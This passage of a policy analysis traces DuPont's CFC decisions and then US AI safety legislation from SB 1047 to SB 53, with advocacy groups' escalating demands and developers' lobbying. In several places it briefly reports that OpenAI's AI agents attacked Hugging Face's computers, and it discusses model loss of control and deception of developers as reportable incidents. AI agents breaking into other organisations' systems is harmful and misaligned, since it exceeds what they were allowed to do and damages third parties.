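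DuPont's position changed several times before and after the treaty.

| Date | Event | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The EPA proposes to extend limits beyond aerosols | Helps to found an industry alliance to resist them |
| September 1986 | A company study finds that growing production would deplete ozone | Supports an international limit on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Supports it, but says the science justifies only a limit on production |
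| Early 1988 | Three US senators ask the company to stop making CFCs | Refuses |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel finds that ozone has already declined over the northern hemisphere | Announces a complete phase-out |
| January 1990 | Congress considers a ban from July 1996 | Warns of "severe economic and social disruption" |
| 1991 | A research expedition reports new findings on the Arctic | Encourages the EPA to speed up the timetable |

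The refusal and the phase-out announcement were only three weeks apart, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The 1990 testimony comes from the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation.

Campaigners and legislators kept seeking stricter limits after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. That November, American lawmakers called for negotiations on a stronger version. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. Environmental groups also turned against some of the substitutes, which damaged the ozone layer too, though much less. In 1990 Congress limited those substitutes and taxed the extra profits that producers could make from scarce CFCs.

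DuPont attributed its decision to phase out CFCs to recent scientific findings. Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, gave this explanation in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* and urged governments to ratify the treaty and begin reviewing it at once. One official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports DuPont's account, since little else of importance is known to have changed in the three weeks between the refusal and the announcement.

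Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had made the more important decision in 1986, largely for commercial reasons. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay for them while CFCs were available. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and few companies had the expertise to make them. If customers bought only 40% as much at five times the price, revenue would double. An international limit would force customers to switch and prevent European producers from undercutting DuPont with CFCs.

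This account also helps explain why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s, the question in INSEAD's teaching case *DuPont's Choice* (2026). DuPont's CFC business was still growing then, and no rule required customers to buy anything more expensive.

*Du Pont*, a critical account from Greenpeace, cites Glas of DuPont on the tremendous potential of a market in which regulation was about to eliminate 70% of $3 billion in annual CFC sales. It also quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, as saying that companies supported the treaty because their patents on CFCs had run out. That explanation is weak, because Smith dates the expiry of the patents to the 1940s, four decades before DuPont changed its position, and company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

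DuPont's research spending is a more reliable sign of what it expected than its statements are. Smith finds that while DuPont was supporting the treaty in 1986 and 1987, it spent less than half as much on CFC substitutes, relative to sales, as it spent on research across the company. Spending on substitutes reached the company's average only in 1988, after governments had signed. When DuPont announced the phase-out, substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont therefore does not seem to have had a finished product that it wanted the treaty to help it sell; the treaty made it worthwhile to develop one.

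The scientific and commercial explanations are compatible. Evidence of damage made strict American rules more likely, which made an international limit more attractive to a company that could develop substitutes. Even DuPont's quick reaction in March 1988 fits both explanations, because its officials knew that the panel's findings would lead governments to act faster. Company minutes from 1986 might show which reason mattered more to DuPont's decision-makers, but not whether the company would have given up CFCs in 1988 without the previous year's agreement on a 50% cut.

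## AI safety advocates after partial wins

Between 2024 and 2026, American AI safety advocates lost a strong bill, won a weaker law and saw other states pass similar laws. By late 2026, many were asking for much more than the weaker law had given them. The laws are only one possible reason for these larger demands, because AI agents had also broken into other organisations' computers by then.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

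SB 1047 lost some of its force before Newsom vetoed it. Lima-Strong recounts that the first version required developers to determine that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" before releasing it. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that the bill's supporters had watered it down and that big technology companies had ignored the concessions. The blog drew on anonymous sources among those supporters.

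The final version of SB 1047 still had strict provisions, none of which are in SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board to set auditing standards and let the attorney general demand unredacted safety records.

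SB 53 started out weaker than SB 1047, and legislators weakened it further in its final weeks. San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill was at its strongest in July 2025. A committee weakened it on 29 August, and legislators made dozens of further changes on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had requested which change, Wiener's staff said they couldn't answer.

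| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the late changes | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
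| Threshold for the main duties | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $100 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

Penalties fell even further from SB 1047 to SB 53 than they did during SB 53's final weeks. For a model that needed $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, 100 times the maximum under SB 53. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an accident that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 a life. Senator Scott Wiener's office confirmed in a press release that SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

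Other late changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. The July version of the bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft could create a safety risk. The final law requires this only if somebody dies or is hurt. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

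Most of what survived is disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it;
- publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model;
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
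- let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers without retaliation.

The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published just after the audits were dropped, described the enforcement as more "trust" than "verify", because the state would depend on insiders to reveal when a company broke its own rules.

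### Later laws in New York, Illinois and California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California passed SB 53. The New York bill contained much of what SB 53 had lost. It protected contractors, covered incidents that raised the risk of serious harm even if none occurred, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident.

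Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Her office said the amended law would keep the 72-hour reporting deadline and set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It described the law as building on California's SB 53. New York requires faster reporting than California and has a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, but the amendments lowered its maximum fine for a first violation to California's level. SB 53 may have weakened New York's law by giving Hochul and the companies a milder law to copy.

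Illinois's SB 315 restored more by requiring annual audits, the main safeguard that California's legislators had removed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) otherwise groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York, as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California later passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies may choose to hire. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and to meet independence standards. The two laws build the profession that mandatory audits would need, but they leave audits voluntary. Legislators introduced both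 bills in early 2025, before SB 53 lost its audit clause, so they did not write the bills to make up for that loss.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the two auditing laws and to make recommendations on four other measures: mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Three of the four resemble provisions that he had vetoed in SB 1047 or that legislators had cut from SB 53. But he asked only for recommendations on these measures, and he was about to leave office.

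### What the groups asked for next

Encode, a youth-led non-profit that had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had sponsored SB 1047 but did not sponsor its successor.

Other groups want to stop companies from developing the most powerful AI. They include ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. None of them is on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53 supporters, but that does not show that they opposed the bill.

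| Group | When SB 53 passed | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsored it and called it a win for California and the AI industry | Asked Congress for binding standards and mandatory audits |
| Secure AI Project | Sponsored it and defended disclosure as a way to gather evidence | Asked Congress for the same |
| FLI | Supported it and called it a landmark | Asked Congress for the same, and wanted immediate limits on AI that improves itself |
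| CAIS | Not a sponsor | Its Action Fund asked Congress for the same, while CAIS backed a campaign for a global slowdown |
| MIRI | Not a registered supporter | Had drafted an international agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| ControlAI | Not a registered supporter | Had joined a broad coalition with unions and religious groups |
| PauseAI | Not a registered supporter | Had joined the same coalition, and its French branch marched for a treaty |

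Twenty organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress for safety standards written and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They called these the minimum they would expect from a federal law.

This is an escalation from SB 53 but a smaller step than SB 1047, which also included audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The main differences are that the government would now set the standards itself and that they would apply across the country. The groups' demands appear to have grown quickly if the comparison starts in 2025, but they were returning to a demand from 2024, this time at the national level.

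FLI's record shows a similar problem. Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, called SB 53 "a landmark moment" (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). Less than three weeks later, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. But FLI had already organised an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It seems to have pursued modest laws and a halt at the same time, emphasising one or the other depending on the occasion.

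The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) changed its tactics more visibly. In October 2026 it supported the launch of Team Human, in which video creators with more than 300 million subscriptions between them asked their audiences to sign a statement. The statement, on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS also ran a songwriting contest and a retreat for people in film and media, and said that all three projects aimed to increase public pressure for regulation. It was still lobbying too, and its Action Fund had signed the letter to the Senate a few weeks earlier.

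The groups that want a halt changed their demands less. PauseAI had called for a pause since 2023, and ControlAI had sought to prohibit superintelligence since at least 2024. MIRI's leaders published a book arguing for an international halt two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban, had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices before the law passed. These demands and tactics came before SB 53, so the law cannot have caused them.

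Stop the AI Race, a separate movement, did become more active. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that on 14 November 2026 the movement held its fourth demonstration since March, with rallies in about 20 cities. The marchers wanted the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. About 150 people took part in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters two months earlier in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, but that rally was on a Thursday morning and the November march was on a Saturday, so the difference in size is weak evidence of growth.

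Advocates' demands also focused more on the latest worries. A nationwide protest in October called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). In November, protesters outside Anthropic carried signs reading "Ban RSI" (Africanews, 2026), referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human help.

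Public statements include much less information about spending. CAIS offered $25,000 in prizes for its songwriting contest and sponsored some creators' videos about AI safety. Team Human says the creators received nothing for joining the campaign itself. None of this shows whether the groups together spent more after SB 53 than before.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Some people asking for a slowdown work for AI companies. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, had 1,386 signatures from AI company employees by 6 October, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow frontier AI. Its reasons are that AI may soon automate AI research and that competition between companies and countries makes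 it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

The employees ask for less than the superintelligence statement does. They want governments to be able to slow AI development if new risks appear, whereas the statement calls for a ban now, to be lifted only if its conditions are met. Team Human calls for an actual slowdown. A person could sign all three, but a government that built the tools to slow development and never used them would satisfy only the employees' demand.

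The letter's signatories are advocates who also work for AI developers, though their signatures do not commit their employers to anything. They could lose work, bonuses or share value if governments slowed the industry, which makes their support more informative than that of people with nothing to lose. However, they may feel safer asking for a rule that would bind their employers' competitors equally.

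In September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on safety controls. Advocates kept up the pressure after the signing. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the safety advocate Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote, "Self-regulation isn't working," and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, who read the accord as an agreement not to be regulated. Legal scholars objected that it left key terms undefined and set no consequences for breaking it. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents, which moved part of the dispute to the courts.

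The Senate letter welcomed companies' recent commitments to transparency but argued that pledges were not enough, because they would provide only as much transparency as the companies allowed. The letter came 13 days before the accord, so its demands cannot have been a response to it. Team Human launched four days after the signing, too soon for the accord to have prompted a campaign on that scale. The accord may have confirmed advocates' distrust, but there is little sign that it changed what they wanted.

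### Incidents and faster progress

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned of catastrophe. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says these two events did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. The Senate letter opens with the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts and does not mention SB 53.

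If SB 53 alone had led advocates to ask for more, the change should have appeared between its signing in September 2025 and the incidents of July 2026. In those months, FLI published the superintelligence statement in October, Stop the AI Race began demonstrating in March, and MIRI published its draft agreement in May, but all three groups had already wanted a pause or halt before SB 53. The letter from Encode, the Secure AI Project and their allies came two months after the Hugging Face attack. This timing suggests that the incidents mattered more than SB 53 to groups that had worked on modest laws, although 20 organisations may also have been preparing similar demands before July.

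At the November marches, people in Paris, Berlin and Montreal asked for the same treaty as people in San Francisco, although California's laws were not a concession to marchers in the other three cities. Because the demand appeared in so many places on the same day, it probably had a common cause. The comparison is imperfect because one movement organised all the marches and supplied the demand.

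Faster progress in AI affects both periods, so its effect is harder to isolate. Wiblin writes that AI may fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and an advocate who believes this may ask for more for that reason alone. Even the timing of the employees' letter is ambiguous, since it dates from the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

Incidents and weak laws can also combine to increase demand for stronger laws. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. If the model attacked another company's computers and injured nobody, the developer would have to report the attack only if it qualified on other grounds, such as causing more than $1 billion in damage or involving dangerous deception of the developer by the model. Such an attack would draw attention to the gap that legislators created when they narrowed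 the definition. It makes little sense to divide the resulting demand for a stronger law between the incident and the law's weakness.

### A small movement with a deadline

AI safety advocacy differs, partly in size, from the movements behind most of the earlier evidence, so those movements' experience is an uncertain guide to it. Moses cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. If three of them took other jobs, the movement there would lose a fifth of its capacity, and counting protests would not reveal the loss. A mass movement could lose thousands of supporters with little effect.

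Many of these people also move between advocacy, government and industry. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 on how to carry out SB 53, lists where its contributors went next. One joined the California agency that receives incident reports, two joined the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and one joined Anthropic. An adviser, Dean Ball, who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, went to OpenAI. People who make such moves might withdraw their support from those they left behind, as successful participants did in the tokenism experiments, or carry their concerns into companies and agencies.

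A few large donors, including Coefficient Giving, pay for much of the work in AI safety. The movement could therefore demobilise because one foundation decided that a law had solved the problem, or that another approach was more promising, whereas a mass movement demobilises when many people separately decide to stay at home. Donors can also expand a movement after a partial win, which may be why professional groups can escalate without first attracting larger crowds.

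The 1963 nuclear test ban reduced visible fallout, and the American antinuclear campaign lost much of its support as a result. SB 53 could not have a similar effect because the harm that AI safety advocates fear is mostly in the future, so the law did not remove anything people could see. Ball told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make average Americans trust AI companies more. If he is right, a disclosure law is unlikely to reassure the public enough to weaken the movement.

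Advocates also believe they have little time. Many of the campaigns described earlier could lose for a decade and try again, as American tobacco-control advocates did. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years can't plan that way, and they may escalate after a partial win simply because another year has passed.

Some groups have tried to make the movement larger and broader. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI together with religious and family organisations and unions, including the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Team Human tries to reach people who have never read about AI policy. Its creators have 300 million subscriptions in total, but it has fewer supporters than that, since many people follow several of the creators and most have not signed anything. If these efforts succeed, research on mass protest may fit AI safety advocacy better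 than it does now.

### How the earlier predictions fare

If Tocqueville was right, Newsom was likely to provoke escalation by accepting the advocates' concern but rejecting their bill. Some advocates did talk about escalating at first. Astral Codex Ten described warnings that the next bill would be much worse for technology companies, and quoted Wiblin asking whether people worried about extinction should ally with unions and artists to support a far broader law. Ball urged advocates instead to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, and suggested audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

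Wiener took an approach close to Ball's, and SB 53 delivered two of the three pieces. The bill's sponsors, at least, therefore moderated after the veto. Astral Codex Ten had doubted that a hidden group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. This doubt was partly justified, because some trade associations still opposed SB 53. The blog's prediction of a policy victory the following year came true in a limited form. The wider alliance appeared in March 2026, about a year and a half after the veto. It included conservative and religious organisations as well as unions, so it was not the turn to the left that Ball had feared.

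A year after their partial win, SB 53's sponsors were still campaigning and had raised their demands. This does not support the idea that a small victory makes activists stop campaigning, which TheClean.org feared would happen with the 2009 climate bill. But professional staff are paid to continue, so their persistence is weaker evidence than volunteers' persistence would be. Some donors or supporters may also have lost interest without saying so.

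In De Vogel and Sun's model, a promise can divide moderates from radicals. The groups disagreed about how much SB 53 mattered, but many continued to work together. FLI signed both the Senate letter and the declaration with PauseAI and ControlAI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the Senate letter as an individual, although its requests fell far short of the treaty MIRI proposed. The model may not apply here, because each group can lobby, publish or sue without a crowd.

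More evidence supports the link between pride and further action that Tausch and Becker found among German students. Kleinman's statement celebrated SB 53, credited a growing movement and said more work remained, much as someone applying their theory would. But the statement was a press release, so it shows only what FLI wanted its supporters to feel.

The evidence is mixed on Buisseret and Bernhardt's warning that small reforms can limit later ones. SB 53 did not prevent further legislation, since California continued to pass AI laws and Illinois added audits. But New York's final law moved towards California's weaker penalties. SB 53 may have made it easier for other states to pass some law but harder to pass a much stronger one.

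### A base to build on or a substitute for a halt

The main argument for building on weak laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write stronger ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that acting early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave society unprotected. They see SB 53 as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project made the same argument when the law passed, calling its requirements "evidence-generating policy". AEI also argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

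A disclosure law can also have effects beyond its penalties. Transformer notes that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care if somebody sues a developer. A company that falls far below its competitors' policies might lose a lawsuit, even though SB 53 creates no liability. Alexandra Tsalidis of FLI, who criticised the law's loopholes, thought even a low fine gave companies some reason to comply.

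People who want a halt doubt that better disclosure will lead to one. In a comment on Moses's article, a reader, Raemon, argued that the next few AI systems would probably not be dangerous themselves, and that the important thing was to slow training. On this view, a safety requirement could work perfectly and still fail, because every model would pass its tests until developers had built one that nobody could control. Raemon expected such requirements to act as a speed bump. Clémence Peyrot of Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, told AFP that only a treaty between states could stop the race and that companies could not be trusted to guarantee safety.

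The best reply from advocates of incremental laws is that a halt would need much of what these laws are beginning to create. Governments could not enforce a treaty without knowing who was training powerful models, and they would need inspectors able to check what companies told them. Incident reports, protected whistleblowers and a profession of independent auditors would help. In their letter, the employees ask for tools to pace AI development partly because such tools do not yet exist. If campaigners rejected every weak law, they might win public support for a halt that no government could verify.

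The strongest counterargument is the timetable. The first public summaries of incidents under SB 53 are due at the start of 2027. California has until May 2027 to set its criteria for approving auditors under SB 813, and the register of auditors under AB 1405 begins in 2029. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in late 2027 would normally apply from 2028. An urgency clause would bring it into force sooner, but requires a two-thirds vote. If AI automates its own development in 2027, much of the evidence will arrive too late to use.

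Both sides could therefore agree about what SB 53 does and still disagree about whether it was worth having. The disagreement depends partly on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether weak laws use up political support that a stronger law would need. There is little direct evidence that weak laws have this effect. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly, and four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. Those figures suggest that the early laws have not persuaded the public that the problem is solved, though they can't show what opinion would have been without the laws.

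A weak law could also do harm if Congress used it as a national model. Advocates might then lose stronger state laws, such as Illinois's audit requirement, in exchange for a federal disclosure rule. To prevent this, the Senate letter calls for a federal minimum that states can exceed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill would override some state laws, including California's.

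Wiblin recommends pursuing both strategies. He expected Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding President Trump's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strong law would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. He suggests passing popular measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection now, while drafting stronger legislation for the days after another shocking incident, when many more legislators may be willing to act. The plan depends on an incident serious enough to change legislators' minds and early enough for a new law to matter.

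## AI developers after partial laws and pledges

AI developers did fairly well in California in 2024 and 2025. Newsom vetoed the bill that most of them disliked, and SB 53 mainly required disclosures that several of them already made. Their political activity didn't fall afterwards, although it should have if partial wins lead firms to settle. However, much of that activity began before SB 53 passed, so the law can't have caused it.

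| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Asked to comply through federal or European frameworks instead | Asked for stricter state and national rules in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave tentative support | Supported it | Dropped its pledge to pause; drafted a federal bill |
| Google | Opposed it unless amended | No registered position | Signed the White House accord |
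| Meta | Expressed concerns | No registered position, but called it a positive step once signed | Set up a Californian political committee; signed the White House accord |

### OpenAI

OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. That August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed SB 1047 because weapons risks were a national security matter that the federal government should handle. The company saw a role for states on issues such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

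The letter also listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. OpenAI said they would back the government's AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None would have put duties like SB 1047's on developers. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill".

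A year later OpenAI tried to change how SB 53 would work instead of opposing it outright. In Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

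OpenAI got a small part of this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. A European code or a private agreement with an agency would not qualify. Legislators may also have had their own reasons for adding the clause.

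Critics doubted that OpenAI wanted consistent rules. Transformer quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who noted that the company had never set out principles for federal regulation and suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) called the request regulatory arbitrage, an attempt to choose the most lenient rulebook available.

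OpenAI's requests in 2026 are harder to explain this way. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and testing. Six days later, OpenAI (2026) endorsed SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. In September, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

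The attack may have changed OpenAI's view of the risk. But the company also had to improve its own monitoring after the attack, so a law requiring similar monitoring would burden its competitors more. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, or expected legislators to act anyway and hoped to influence the text. If reputation was the main reason, OpenAI's interest would probably fade as people forget the attack. If it was worried about the risk, it would probably keep lobbying for the new duties even when they become expensive.

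### Anthropic

Anthropic softened its position on Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after legislators made many, but not all, of the amendments it had proposed. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of its amendments. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill. On 21 August, after the changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between its original form and the company's version. It said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though the company was not certain.

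SB 53 gave the company more of what it had requested in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Companies write and publish their own safety plans | Yes |
| No new state agency for frontier models | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Yes, except when lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblower protection for employees but not contractors | Yes |
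| Liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe | No |

The missing item was the one Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, Anthropic had also warned that under a law that required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It nevertheless supported SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. It told the Assembly that the bill would put existing practices into law and stop competition from pushing developers to cut back their safety programmes.

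Anthropic may have made that argument because it was concerned about risk, or because it wanted competitors held to a standard it already met. Those competitors would be other large developers, since Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies. Its support for SB 53 is therefore poor evidence that the bill was a way to keep out start-ups.

In February 2026 Anthropic cut back a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 could not prevent this because it lets developers choose what their frameworks contain and change them later, as long as they publish a justification within 30 days.

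Anthropic may never have expected to keep the pledge once doing so hurt the company. Or it may still have favoured a pause but thought that stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic should support a law that would force all developers to pause together, including when it is ahead.

Anthropic also shifted towards federal legislation. In August 2024 it accepted that federal rules might be better in theory but feared that Congress would not act in time. By October 2026 it had drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws, including California's. Its earlier support for SB 53 suggests that escaping that law was not its only aim. It may have valued SB 53 partly as a step towards a national rule, and a federal bill would also limit what stricter states could demand.

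### Google and Meta

There is less public evidence of Google's and Meta's positions. A legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed Google as opposed to SB 1047 unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". In June 2024 a Meta vice president complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta released models that anyone could download and modify, so a duty to control what happened to them later would have been harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta also thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

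Neither company is listed as a registered supporter or opponent of SB 53, and nor is OpenAI, though this doesn't mean they stayed out of the debate. Transformer reported that opponents were making their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers, and that Meta launched a political committee called Meta California in August 2025. At about that time, Meta was also the main holdout among frontier developers in signing the European code of practice. When Meta later called SB 53 a positive step, it may therefore have been expressing relief that the law was mild more than a preference for regulation.

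### The trade associations

In 2024 the associations hardly tried to negotiate. The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups said in *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations asked for a veto, arguing that the harms the bill targeted were theoretical but the damage to California's economy was real.

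SB 53 divided industry groups. The California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended, and thanked Wiener for his changes. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), still opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the last amendments.

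The more cooperative groups kept asking for further concessions: 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a penalty, less frequent reports on internal models, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also objected that the law's main duties applied only to the largest companies, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller developers could build risky models.

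The associations' request to extend the law to smaller developers would have burdened rivals of the largest ones, so it is stronger evidence of an attempt to raise rivals' costs than Anthropic's support is. The request could also have been a tactic to bring start-ups into the opposition, or a sincere point about risk, since the experts Newsom had convened made a similar criticism. But if the associations cared mainly about risk, they should have been willing to accept stricter duties for everyone in return for wider coverage, and they also asked for lighter penalties.

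CCIA then continued the dispute in other states. It testified against a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The campaign to override state laws

Attempts to preempt state AI laws at the federal level began before SB 53 passed. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When that failed, the White House and later a bipartisan pair of representatives tried other ways to preempt state laws.

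| Date | Step | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes on the ten-year ban | Senators remove it by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
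| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose overriding state laws for three years | State legislators protest |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Not passed |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan outlines a version that would let stricter state laws stand | Full text not published |

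The executive branch had some influence without a new statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) does not establish that they caused it.

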